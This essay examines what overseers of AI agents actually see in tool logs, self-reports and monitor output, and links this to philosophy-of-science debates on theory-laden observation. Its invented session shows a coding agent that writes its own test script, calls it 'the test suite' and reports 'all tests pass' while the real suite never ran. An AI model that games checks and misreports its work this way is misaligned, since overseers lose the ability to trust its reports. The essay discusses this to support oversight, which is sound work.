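# Whether AI overseers can get observations that are not already the model's interpretations

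## What do overseers of an AI agent actually see, and who wrote it?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, in many steps, using other programs as tools. Agents write and run software, search the web, answer customers and book flights, often with nobody watching. An overseer, which may be a person, an institution or another program, has to judge whether the agent did what it should. The model being judged is called the overseen model. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, overseers need to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. Much of the evidence they get is text that the agent wrote.

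Typically, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, leaves the desk, and returns to a message from the agent reporting that it has fixed the bug and all tests pass. (Tests are small programs that run a piece of software and check that it does what it should.) The developer may glance at the changed lines before moving on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation has long assumed that a designer decides what the operator sees, as when an engineer builds the altimeter that a pilot reads. The coding agent is new in that it writes the message about its own behaviour.

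The message may still be true, but a developer needs something to check it against, so it helps to know what else the developer can see and who wrote it.

### The parts of the record

A language model only produces text, so other software has to do things like open files and send emails for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a typical arrangement. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in the inputs, such as the file to read or the command to run. The software carries out the call and sends the result back as text. The model reads the result and writes another call, and this repeats until it stops calling tools, usually because it has a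 final answer.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, uses "agent" to mean the harness and the model working together. That is sensible for judging performance, but it is better to consider the two separately when judging evidence, because they write different parts of the record.

The harness records each tool call and its result in the tool log. The transcript contains the tool log and the text the model produced along the way. Some of that text comes before the action, such as a plan or a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The transcript ends with the self-report, the message in which the agent tells the user what it did and what resulted. In more complex systems, the log can also include searches, reads and writes to the agent's memory,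 and messages between agents. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists all of these among its event types.

Even a complete log of an agent's session doesn't establish the outcome by itself. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer that the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) specifies a format for session logs in which the harness records the prompts, the chain of thought, the replies and every tool call with its result. The paper still treats the outcome as something that such a log does not yet establish.

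Transcripts are long, and the first reader is often a monitor, which is a program that reads evidence about an agent and flags bad conduct. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models are now commonly used as monitors. Such a monitor may review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking the chain of thought for an intent to misbehave. A company may also use several layers of monitors. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has probes that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, as well as a human response.

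How much of this an overseer sees depends on who the overseer is, and someone has to decide what each overseer's view leaves out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing users consequential steps and the current state, developers detailed trajectories and errors, and auditors information such as the version of the policy in force and the permissions the agent held.

### One session, field by field

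The following session is invented, and tidier than real ones. The owner of a web shop tells a coding agent that some customers get their discount twice, and asks it to fix this and make sure the tests pass. The agent reads the file `cart.py` and changes a few lines. It then writes a short script of its own, `check_cart.py`, runs it, saves the change to the project's history, and reports back. In the tool log, the entry for the test run is a single line:

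`14:04:31 | Bash | Run the test suite | python check_cart.py | All 12 tests passed | exit 0 | 0.4 s`

| Field | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:04:31 | The harness, from the computer's clock |
| Tool | Bash, which runs typed commands | The model, choosing from a list it received |
| Description | Run the test suite | The model |
| Command | python check_cart.py | The model |
| Output | All 12 tests passed | A program, which the model had written a minute earlier |
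| Exit code | 0 | The harness recorded it; the program set it |
| Duration | 0.4 s | The harness |

Only the time and the duration are recorded without relying on anything the model wrote. The exit code comes close. It is a number that a program returns when it ends, and by convention 0 means that nothing went wrong. The model can't type a different number into that field, but the program that ran sets the value, and in this session the model wrote the program. A script that prints "All 12 tests passed" and then ends normally returns 0 whether or not it tested anything.

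The model wrote both the command and the description beside it, but they are different kinds of text. The computer executed `python check_cart.py`, so an overseer can read the command as something the model did, without having to believe anything the model asserts. The description, "Run the test suite", is a caption, and it is misleading because the shop has a test suite and `check_cart.py` is not it. Captions like this can be the most visible part of the record. A reply in *Inconsistent Hook Payload*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, explains that the readable title a user sees in the chat for a shell command is the description from the tool call.

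Next the agent runs `git commit -am "Fix double discount, all tests pass"`, which saves the change to the project's history with a short message. Git, the program that keeps the history, prints an identifier it has computed, a count of changed files and lines, and a copy of the message. So the agent's words "all tests pass" now appear in the output field, where a hurried reader expects text the computer generated. They also appear in the project's history, where colleagues may read them long after the session's log is gone. Git takes the author's name from its settings, so on the shop owner's machine the entry may well carry the owner's name.

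The agent then writes its closing summary: "I fixed the double discount in `cart.py`. All tests pass." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions from claims about outcomes, and this summary contains both. A reader can easily check in the log that the agent edited `cart.py`. "All tests pass" is harder to check. It is true of twelve tests that the model wrote for this task, but the shop's own suite never ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that readers most need to check outcome claims, which a log of actions is least able to confirm directly.

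Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also describe the log as a record that the agent does not compose, unlike the plan and the report. This is true of the list of calls, because in an ordinary harness the model can't remove a call or reword it afterwards. It is less true of what each entry contains. In the format that Anthropic documents for its coding agent, the harness supplies the session identifier and working directory, but the agent writes the tool's input. When the agent writes a file, that input includes the file's whole text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich find the same mixture in their own material, because some harnesses offer a task-list tool. An agent that uses it writes its plan through tool calls, so the plan appears in the log among the file edits.

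The model also affects which entries the log contains. There is an entry for `check_cart.py` because the model ran it, and none for the shop's suite because the model did not run it, whether deliberately or by oversight. Even if every harness-written field were accurate, the log would show only what the model tried.

An overseer can't tell from a name like "execution record" who did the recording. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates logging built into the agent's own environment from logging that observes the agent at its outer boundary. In one design, from *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent fills in an "Agent Execution Record" itself, and separate programs keep a second record to compare with it. Anthropic explains that when Claude calls a tool that runs on Anthropic's servers rather than the customer's, such as web search, the customer's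 software doesn't run the tool but receives an account of what ran and what came back. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that no field in any log can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

If the shop owner had opened the part of the session marked "thinking", the text there would have come from yet another author. Anthropic's documentation for this feature, *Thinking*, says the text is a summary of the model's reasoning written by a different model. No setting returns the raw chain of thought, and the newest Claude models return no thinking text at all by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar policy for its older models o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning users see only in summarised form.

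### Three questions that sound like one

A shop owner who no longer trusts the closing message might ask for the raw data instead. "Raw data" could mean at least three things.

It could mean evidence free of the overseen model's framing, meaning its choices about what to mention, what to leave out and how to describe things. The timestamp meets this standard, but the caption "Run the test suite" does not. Authorship is a good but imperfect guide to whose framing the evidence carries. If a colleague reads the agent's summary and types "discount bug fixed" into the shop's list of open problems, the entry still carries the model's framing even though a human wrote it.

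The owner might instead want evidence free of any AI model's framing, a stricter demand that current practice often fails to meet. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Suppose such a monitor ignores captions and summaries, looks only at which programs ran and when, and reports that the shop's test suite never ran. The monitor, rather than the overseen model, chose the content and wording of that report, and it may have blind spots of its own. The summarised chain of thought is worse by this standard because it carries the framing of two models.

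On the most demanding reading, the evidence must be free of all interpretation. The 0 in the exit field signals success because programmers agreed that it should. The log has a line for each tool call because an engineer thought tool calls were worth recording. "Passed" means that the software did what the test writer considered correct. Some philosophers of science hold that all observation is theory-laden, meaning that its content or significance depends on the observer's assumptions. If they are right, this is also true of evidence about AI agents.

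An observation can be free of any AI model's interpretation and still depend on a human's. Suppose the shop owner runs the old test suite, which a colleague wrote by hand two years ago, on a machine the agent can't reach, and one test fails. No AI model chose that test or described its result. But the result counts as a failure only according to the colleague's idea of how discounts should work, and the shop may have changed its rules since then. The owner should still find this evidence very useful for most purposes.

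Treating the questions as one makes bad arguments look good. Every observation depends on somebody's assumptions, but not necessarily the overseen model's, so the fact that all evidence needs interpreting doesn't make a tool log no better than the agent's own summary. Nor does a log contain bare facts just because a machine recorded it automatically. In the invented session, the model wrote the command, the caption and the program that produced the output. An observation can also be free of framing without being useful. The timestamp is as free of framing as anything in the log, but it doesn't show whether customers still get their discount twice.

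An overseer can reasonably ask for a statement of whose assumptions are in the evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes a similar rule that the word "verified" should not stand alone. Under this rule, a record that uses the word should identify who or what did the checking, what evidence the check used, how separate the checker was from the agent, and what rule decided when to stop checking. Where full independence is impossible, the record should state which assumptions the checker and the agent share and what risk remains.

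## Is any observation free of interpretation?

Philosophers of science argued for much of the twentieth century about whether any observation is free of interpretation. The claim that all observation is theory-laden was a reply to logical empiricism, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and hoped to find observations free of theory. The logical empiricists treated a scientific theory as a set of sentences. To test a theory, a scientist derives predictions from it and compares them with sentences reporting what somebody observed. The test is fair only if the reports don't already favour the theory, so the logical empiricists looked for a language of observation that supporters of any theory could use.

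### Pointer readings

People are rarely wrong about how things look to them, but nobody else can check such reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates this with a colleague who drips an unknown liquid into a litmus solution and describes how the colour looks to her. Her listeners can't check whether her words stand for the experience they would have had themselves. Carl Hempel, a leading logical empiricist, proposed that reports should state facts that anyone present can confirm, such as that the pointer of an instrument coincides with a numbered mark on a dial, a test substance changes colour, or the amplifier of a Geiger counter clicks. The logical empiricists also had a political motive for wanting such evidence. The Nazis held that Jews and Aryans think so differently that Einstein's physics was unsuitable for German students,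 and the logical empiricists answered that observations should decide between theories, whoever makes them.

Anyone can read a pointer, but the reading has no bearing on a theory until somebody adds more theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point decades before Hempel, in a passage that appears in Norwood Russell Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1965; first published 1958). Duhem imagines a visitor to a laboratory who watches a spot of light move along a scale as a mirror swings on an iron bar. The visitor can follow the spot as well as the physicist can. When he asks what the physicist is doing, the physicist answers that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some coils, and that the visitor would need a course in electricity to understand why.

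It also proved hard to say where observation ends. John Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, recalls an example from Victor Lenzen, who wrote for the logical empiricists' encyclopedia. A physicist measuring a current treats the meter's pointer as an extension of the observer, but when calibrating the meter, the physicist observes the pointer itself. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine attacked a more ambitious version of the programme, which aimed to translate every meaningful statement into statements about immediate experience. He pointed out that nobody had got beyond a sketch of the translation.

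Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gave a reason to expect such failures. The best attempts at a neutral language for observations started from a scientific theory or everyday speech and removed the terms that went beyond perception. The resulting languages still contained expectations about nature, and they stopped working when those expectations were wrong. Most philosophers of science have since stopped looking for a neutral language.

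### Tycho and Kepler at dawn

Hanson imagines two astronomers, Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe, on a hill at dawn. Kepler believes that the sun is fixed and the earth moves, while Brahe believes that the earth is fixed and the sun moves around it. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing in the east.

One reason to say yes is that the same light forms the same image on both men's retinas. Hanson replies that a retinal image is a physical state, whereas seeing is an experience. A drunk or distracted person may not see the sun even though their retina registers it as usual. A better reason to say yes is that both men are aware of a yellow-white disc between a patch of blue and a patch of green, and would draw it the same way. On this view, they start from the same data and then interpret it differently.

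Hanson denies that seeing and interpreting are separate steps. His evidence is a line drawing of a transparent cube, which most people see sometimes from above and sometimes from below. The lines stay the same when the view switches, and so would a viewer's sketch of them. If the difference came from an interpretation added afterwards, the viewer would need time to make it. Herodotus was once halfway through interpreting the Persian wars, but nobody is ever halfway through seeing the cube from above. Hanson also rejects the reply that the interpretation is instantaneous, because nothing could count as evidence for an act that nobody notices performing. He thinks the change is in how the viewer's perception is organised, and that this organisation is not an extra item in the drawing, just as a plot is not an extra detail in a story.

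The objection about evidence is weaker now that many cognitive scientists model perception as unconscious inference. *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (Yamaguchi and Sugio, 2025) restates Hanson's thesis in those terms. But this does little to weaken his conclusion, because if the visual system infers a cube from some lines, it applies its assumptions before the viewer has any experience to interpret.

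Hanson's second argument is about what observation is for. A theory is true or false and a picture of the sunrise is neither, so an observation can bear on a theory only if it includes something that a sentence could express. Hanson calls this element "seeing that". Seeing an X-ray tube includes seeing that it would smash if dropped on stone. At dawn Tycho sees that the sun is starting its daily journey round the earth, and Kepler sees that the earth is turning them both back towards the sun. This is the background to the sentence that gave the thesis its name: "There is a sense, then, in which seeing is a 'theory-laden' undertaking."

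Hanson says "a sense" because he thinks that in another sense the astronomers do see the same thing. They look at one object and share much knowledge about it, and neither expects the sun to grin or crack into ice cubes. Hanson also accepts that physicists sometimes report bare appearances, such as an oscillating needle or a faint streak. He regards these as genuine observations, typical of experiments in which people don't yet know what they are looking at.

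### Kuhn and the playing cards

Kuhn made a bolder claim about scientific revolutions, in which scientists replace their paradigm, the shared body of theory, method and model solutions they normally work within. The world itself doesn't change, he wrote, but "the scientist afterward works in a different world." He compared this shift to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit.

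Kuhn acknowledged that such drawings don't show that past experience affects perception. For evidence that it does, he turned to psychology, particularly an experiment that Bruner and Postman reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949). They showed 28 students five playing cards each, one at a time, using a device that controlled how long each card was visible. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

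On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but at one second they had identified only 89.7 per cent of the trick cards. One student called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in succession. Students who met a trick card before seeing any other card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, while those who had already seen two or three trick cards needed 84.

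All but one of the students reported a trick card as normal at least once. The card may have looked normal to them, or they may have glimpsed something and guessed. Other answers are harder to explain as guesses. Half the students described red spades or clubs as an in-between colour, such as purple, rusty black or "black in red light", which nobody would expect on a playing card. Bruner and Postman had painted the red cards themselves in a slightly wrong shade, but only 15 per cent of students gave such answers for normal red cards with the same paint.

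The reason the trick cards took longer is less clear. Bruner and Postman thought that people resist recognising what they don't expect. FORRT's replication database lists one repetition of *On the Perception of Incongruity*, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities."

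Kuhn warned that such experiments could only be suggestive. Bruner and Postman could say that a student had misperceived a card because they had the card. Scientists have no such independent check on what they see in nature, so Kuhn looked for indirect evidence in history. Between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times in places where Uranus must have been. One of the best observers saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. In 1781 William Herschel noticed something odd and announced a comet, and months passed before another astronomer suggested it was a planet. The example suits Kuhn less well than the cards do, because Herschel's eyes received different information. His much better telescope showed him a disc where others had seen a point.

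### Perception, meaning and attention

The cards and the Uranus story may illustrate different effects. A theory could change what an observer experiences, what the words in the report mean, or what the observer bothers to look at and write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these effects separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend developed the argument about meaning. In a 1965 essay quoted by Norton, he held that observation sentences get their meaning from the theories connected with them. "Mass", for instance, has different meanings in Newton's and Einstein's physics. If he is right, two fundamentally different theories might not share a single observation sentence. Feyerabend wrote that "each theory will possess its own experience" and that no experiment could decide between them.

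Norton considers this the most rigorous version of the thesis, but thinks it fails because the people in a dispute can usually go back to an earlier stage of the experiment and describe it in words that favour neither side. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier did this in the eighteenth century. Priestley tested a gas by mixing it with another over water and noting how far the water level changed. He took the change to measure phlogiston, the substance he believed burning things release. Lavoisier learned the method from him and later decided that it measured oxygen, but he kept reporting water levels. The term "water level" also rests on assumptions, but neither man disputed them.

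A theory can affect what people attend to without changing what they experience or what their words mean. Kuhn considers what different physicists would measure if they watched a stone swinging on a string. A follower of Aristotle, who thought the stone was falling with difficulty towards its natural resting place, would measure its weight, the height from which it fell and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo, who saw a pendulum, measured the weight, the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. Both sets of measurements could be accurate, but nobody could derive Galileo's laws from the Aristotelian's set.

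Attention also affects which observations people keep. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops by lighting them with a flash and drawing what he saw. His drawings were symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find irregular splashes. Going back through his old drawings, he found that he had recorded some irregular splashes but set them aside as accidents. In 1978 James Christy noticed a fuzzy bump on photographs of Pluto, which turned out to be its largest moon, Charon. He then found the bump on older photographs, many of which he had already examined carefully for another purpose.

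### Does knowing better change what people see?

Some of the disagreement comes from the verb "see". Norton accuses Hanson of conflating two senses of it, one about how vision works and the other about what happens in the viewer's mind. If two people look at a house and only one recognises it as a childhood home, they see the same thing in the first sense but not in the second. Norton finds nothing mysterious in this.

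The charge is only partly fair to Hanson, who distinguishes a sense in which the astronomers see the same thing from one in which they don't, and asks which is more useful for understanding science. Norton also allows that Hanson may never have meant to cast doubt on objectivity. According to *What Is Kuhn's Problem?*, Hanson regarded coming to see something differently as a rational process, and readers miss this when they group him with Kuhn. Norton's objection is stronger against Kuhn's comparison between revolutions and gestalt switches. The switch from seeing a duck to seeing a rabbit happens automatically and in private, whereas scientists choose between theories through long public argument.

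A factual question remains about whether beliefs can alter visual experience at all. Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, defended the possibility of theory-neutral observation. He relied on illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Fodor concluded that perception is encapsulated, meaning that it works without access to most of what the perceiver knows. The visual system may have built-in assumptions, and these may even cause the illusion. But they are not the kind of theory that scientists hold or give up, and if encapsulation is right, Tycho and Kepler share them.

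Paul Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that encapsulation wouldn't make perception neutral, because an assumption built into everybody's eyes and brain is still an assumption and may be false. He also thought that perception probably isn't encapsulated. *Is perception informationally encapsulated?* (2001) summarises his two reasons: the brain has many pathways leading from higher regions back to those that handle perception, and perceptual learning can change the wiring of the perceptual systems. Fodor (1988) replied that Churchland's arguments fail, whether or not their conclusions are true.

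Churchland's first point is correct, but it matters less for science than it seems to. A bias that every observer shares can mislead all of them, but it gives neither side an advantage unless it happens to favour one of the theories in dispute. As for learning, training is different from belief. Kuhn describes people who wear goggles that turn the visual field upside down. They are badly disoriented at first, and after a time the scene rights itself. Knowing from the start what the goggles do doesn't help. A trained musician may hear at once that an oboe is out of tune, as Hanson says, but reading about acoustics isn't enough to acquire that ability.

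Fodor's argument also has a gap. Edward (2011), in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, points out that an illusion could persist even if knowledge changed the experience in some other way. And even if Fodor were entirely right, his argument would cover only part of what scientists call observation. Ishida and Tsugita, in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, distinguish perceptual experience from perceptual judgment. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees them as unequal but judges them equal, and records the judgment.

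### When expectation wins

In *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, William Brewer and Bruce Lambert reviewed the evidence from psychology and the history of science and concluded that Fodor was right about the illusions but wrong to think that beliefs never influence perception. In one experiment they describe, people first looked at pictures of animals and then at an ambiguous drawing that could be a rat or a man. They were far more likely to see the rat, although no rat was among the pictures. In another, first-year students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall and reported what happened. Those who had predicted that the heavier ball would fall faster were more likely to report that it did.

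In each of these experiments the stimulus was ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge. Brewer and Lambert argue that expectations have a strong effect only under such conditions, because the senses then provide little information to counter them. The history of N-rays fits their argument well. René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced the discovery of this new form of radiation in 1903, and about a hundred scientists later published more than 300 papers on it. One method of detecting the rays was to judge by eye whether a small spark had become brighter. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly disturbed the apparatus so that no rays could reach the detector, Blondlot's observers still reported detecting them.

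Brewer and Lambert think it unlikely, however, that anyone's theory could make a needle that points clearly to 10 on a scale from 1 to 10 look like it points to 4. Pointer readings couldn't provide a language free of theory, since a reading means nothing without assumptions about the instrument. But Hempel was right to value them, because people who disagree about everything else will usually agree on where the needle is.

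Tycho's experience counts against the view that people see what they expect. In 1572 he saw a new star, a supernova, although both Aristotle's theory and his own experience had led him to believe that the heavens could not change. Kuhn uses the same period to support the view. Western astronomers began to report changes in the heavens in the half-century after Copernicus proposed that the earth moves, and Kuhn doubts that this was an accident, since Chinese astronomers had recorded new stars and sunspots long before. He may be right about what Europeans had neglected to look for or record, but Tycho saw the star even though he never accepted that the earth moves.

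This review can establish only so much, because most of the experiments used non-scientists. Scientists often work at the edge of what their instruments can detect, where Brewer and Lambert expect beliefs to have the most influence. They also suspect that theories do more harm after the observation than during it. In an earlier experiment by Brewer and another psychologist, Clark Chinn, some people read that dinosaurs were warm-blooded and others read that they were cold-blooded. People in both groups found the same piece of data more believable if it agreed with what they had read. Physicists have noticed that published measurements of physical constants tend to cluster around one value for years and then jump to another. The likely reason is that experimenters look for sources of error until their result resembles the accepted one and then stop, even though every pointer reading along the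 way may be correct.

### What survives

Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis* (2011) describes the strong form of the thesis as the claim that people can perceive only what their worldview "permits and requires". Tycho's star and Worthington's photographs count against this claim. So do the playing cards, since most students eventually recognised a kind of card they had probably never seen.

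A weaker thesis still holds, which is that every observation used as evidence depends on assumptions, whether or not the observer is aware of them. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature relies on a theory about how thermometers respond to heat, and if that theory is false, the reading is worthless as evidence. But the doctor can't work out from the theory whether the patient has a fever. A critic who claims that an assumption settled a result in advance has to show how it did so in that particular case.

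Observers can also affect a result in ways unrelated to their expectations. Astronomers used to time a star by watching it cross a set of lines in the telescope. In the 1790s Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, found that his assistant David Kinnebrook consistently recorded times more than half a second later than his own. Neither man had a theory about the stars that led him to expect his own figure. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel concluded in 1823 that careful observers can differ by a constant amount that they can't help. Astronomers later built a machine to measure each observer's error, using artificial stars whose true crossing times they could determine.

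## How can an observation that assumes a theory still test a claim?

Philosophers after Hanson and Kuhn accepted that every observation relies on assumptions, as a doctor's thermometer reading does. They asked which assumptions a given observation relies on and whether any of them come from the claim being tested.

Scientists use theories to decide what to look for, to describe what they find, and to justify trusting their instruments, as the philosopher Peter Kosso explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998). If they used a single theory for all of this and then tested that same theory, it would seem bound to pass. Yet scientists have often made observations that counted against the theory they held. Kosso suggests that every scientific observation may depend on some theory, but it needn't be the theory being tested.

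Roush (2004) puts this in terms of probability in *Testability and the Unity of Science*. Suppose C is a hypothesis about cells and L is a claim about how a microscope's lenses work. Then P(L | C) = P(L), so learning that C is true would not change the probability of L. A biologist may badly want C to be true, but that gives her no reason to trust the microscope more or less.

A fair test is harder when one theory covers both the instrument and the thing observed. Kosso's approach, as Roush describes it, is to divide the theory into the part that supports the evidence and the part that benefits from it, and to ask how far the truth of one depends on the truth of the other. Roush thinks a fair test is possible even for a physical theory of everything, whose parts nobody could easily separate. In her view, people who deny this confuse whether two things are independent in fact with whether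 our reasons for believing in them are independent. Even if lenses and cells turn out to obey the same laws, a biologist's reasons for trusting the lenses may not depend on her hypothesis about cells. Overseers of AI agents need the same distinction, because an agent's own commands fill much of its log. The agent and the log are therefore never wholly separate, but an overseer can have reasons for trusting an entry that don't depend on the agent's word.

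### Tests that a theory could fail

In *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory*, Franklin, Anderson and colleagues (1989) discuss a case without this separation. Someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. The thermometer relies on the hypothesis under test, because it works only if mercury expands when it gets hotter. The remedy is to calibrate it against a thermometer that doesn't depend on expansion, such as one that measures the pressure of a gas held at constant volume.

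Even an uncalibrated mercury thermometer would be enough to test part of the claim that all objects expand when heated. If an iron bar failed to lengthen while the mercury rose, that would count against the claim. But the experiment couldn't reveal that mercury itself was an exception.

In some experiments, assuming the claim being tested does no harm. The physicist Robert Millikan designed his measurements of the electric charge on tiny oil drops on the assumption that charge comes in units of one fixed size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher James Woodward as saying that Millikan might well have found no such unit. The assumption motivated the measurements and provided words for describing them, but it didn't guarantee the result.

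Millikan's apparatus could produce results that contradicted his expectations, but those expectations still influenced which results he published. On 16 April 1912 he was satisfied with his measurements of one drop and wrote "Publish" beside them. Then he calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the measurements or explained why he left them out.

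An assumption can also settle an experiment's outcome before it starts. Physicists at Fermilab, the American particle laboratory, planned a neutrino experiment that would record a collision only if a particle called a muon came out. At the time, physicists generally believed that weak neutral currents, a type of interaction in which no muon appears, did not exist. The planned experiment would have missed them even if they had occurred in the detector. After theorists told the team that a new theory predicted neutral currents, the team changed the design, and the experiment became one of the first to find them.

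Sometimes nobody has an independent instrument to calibrate against. Physicists detect gravitational waves from colliding black holes using models based on Einstein's general relativity, which few other experiments have tested under such conditions. Using the resulting picture of the black holes to prove the models right would be circular. Physicists instead use other checks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of work by the philosopher Jamee Elder. They subtract the modelled signal from the data and check that the remainder looks like noise. They also estimate the black holes' properties separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and compare the results. Both estimates assume relativity, but they may well disagree if it is wrong.

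An overseer who has only an agent's own account can likewise check whether that account is internally consistent. This check is weaker than calibration, because a consistent account can still be false.

### From readings to facts

Scientists also need assumptions to get from individual readings to anything a theory could explain. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguish data, such as thermometer readings, from phenomena, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. To find the melting point, a chemist can put powdered lead in a thin tube with a temperature sensor fixed to the outside, heat it, and note the reading when the tube changes colour. Repeated trials give slightly different readings. The lead may be impure, the sensor isn't quite at the sample's temperature, and the observer can't tell exactly when melting begins.

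So the chemist takes the mean of many readings, calculates a margin of error, and reports something like 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees. The mean needn't match any single reading, but it is a good estimate of the melting point if the causes of error act independently, have roughly equal effects that add together, and push the reading up as often as down. A theory of molecular structure should explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, though no theory could explain why a particular reading was a little high.

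For Bogen and Woodward, this makes the old disputes about what people really see much less important. The chemist's assumptions are about tubes, sensors and statistics, and someone who rejects the theory of molecular structure can accept them all. The same was true when the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his equipment also picked up his teacher, A. V. Hill, walking heavily up and down the stairs outside. Katz could easily tell when Hill's footsteps were affecting the recording, and he didn't need a theory of nerves to do so.

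Averaging reduces only errors that vary between readings. If a sensor always reads two degrees low, averaging a thousand readings will give a precise answer that is still two degrees low.

### The same dots in two microscopes

Switching to a different kind of instrument may reveal a constant error. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking describes an example from his first experience in a laboratory. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots called dense bodies. Biologists guessed that the dots had a role in the biology of blood, but Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope was producing them.

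Skaer's test used slices of platelet fixed to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He compared pictures from the electron microscope with pictures of the same slices from a fluorescence microscope, using the letters to find the same spot in both. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures that he had been wrong.

An electron microscope sends electrons through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope picks up light that the specimen re-emits. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern. His argument doesn't require knowing what the dots are or having a correct theory of the microscope. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that people had misunderstood how microscopes form images, but they went on believing the images, as the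 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* notes.

Hacking says that such agreement is an excellent but not conclusive reason. Skaer used both microscopes on the same slice. Their agreement ruled out the electron microscope as the source of the dots, but it couldn't rule out damage from cutting the slice.

The grid provides a different kind of check, because its makers already know what a microscope should show. They draw a large version in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. If the letters appear under the microscope as drawn, it has shown a known pattern correctly.

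### Removing the prism

Robert Wood used a similar check in 1904 against N-rays, the radiation that René Blondlot believed he had discovered. Wood couldn't see any effect of the rays, which his hosts blamed on his eyes. But he could control whether the supposed conditions for the rays were present and check whether the observers' reports changed with them. He described the results in a letter to *Nature*, reprinted in Kook Science's *N-ray*.

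Wood's hosts believed that a hand in the path of the rays would change the brightness of a small screen lit by a spark. Wood asked them to announce when he put his hand there. They never got it right, and they reported the screen brightening and darkening while his hand was still. They also believed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, which they traced in a dark room with a thin line of luminous paint. Wood secretly removed the prism. Blondlot insisted that he saw the same pattern as before, according to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*. In another test, Wood asked which way the prism was facing, and the observers were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue.

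The observers reported the same pattern with and without the prism, so their reports couldn't show whether the prism was bending any rays. This was much better evidence against the rays than another visitor failing to see them, because it didn't depend on whose eyes were more sensitive.

The laboratory's photographs were open to such mistakes too, because the experimenter made them by moving the plate by hand every five seconds, so that one image built up with the rays and another without them. Wood estimated that the brightness of the spark varied by 25 per cent on its own. He also suspected that the experimenter, who knew which exposure was which, might unconsciously be giving one image a fraction of a second longer. He proposed repeating the work with two screens that looked the same, one containing wet paper, which supposedly blocked the rays, and the other dry paper. One person would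 choose the screen, and another would take the photographs without knowing the choice.

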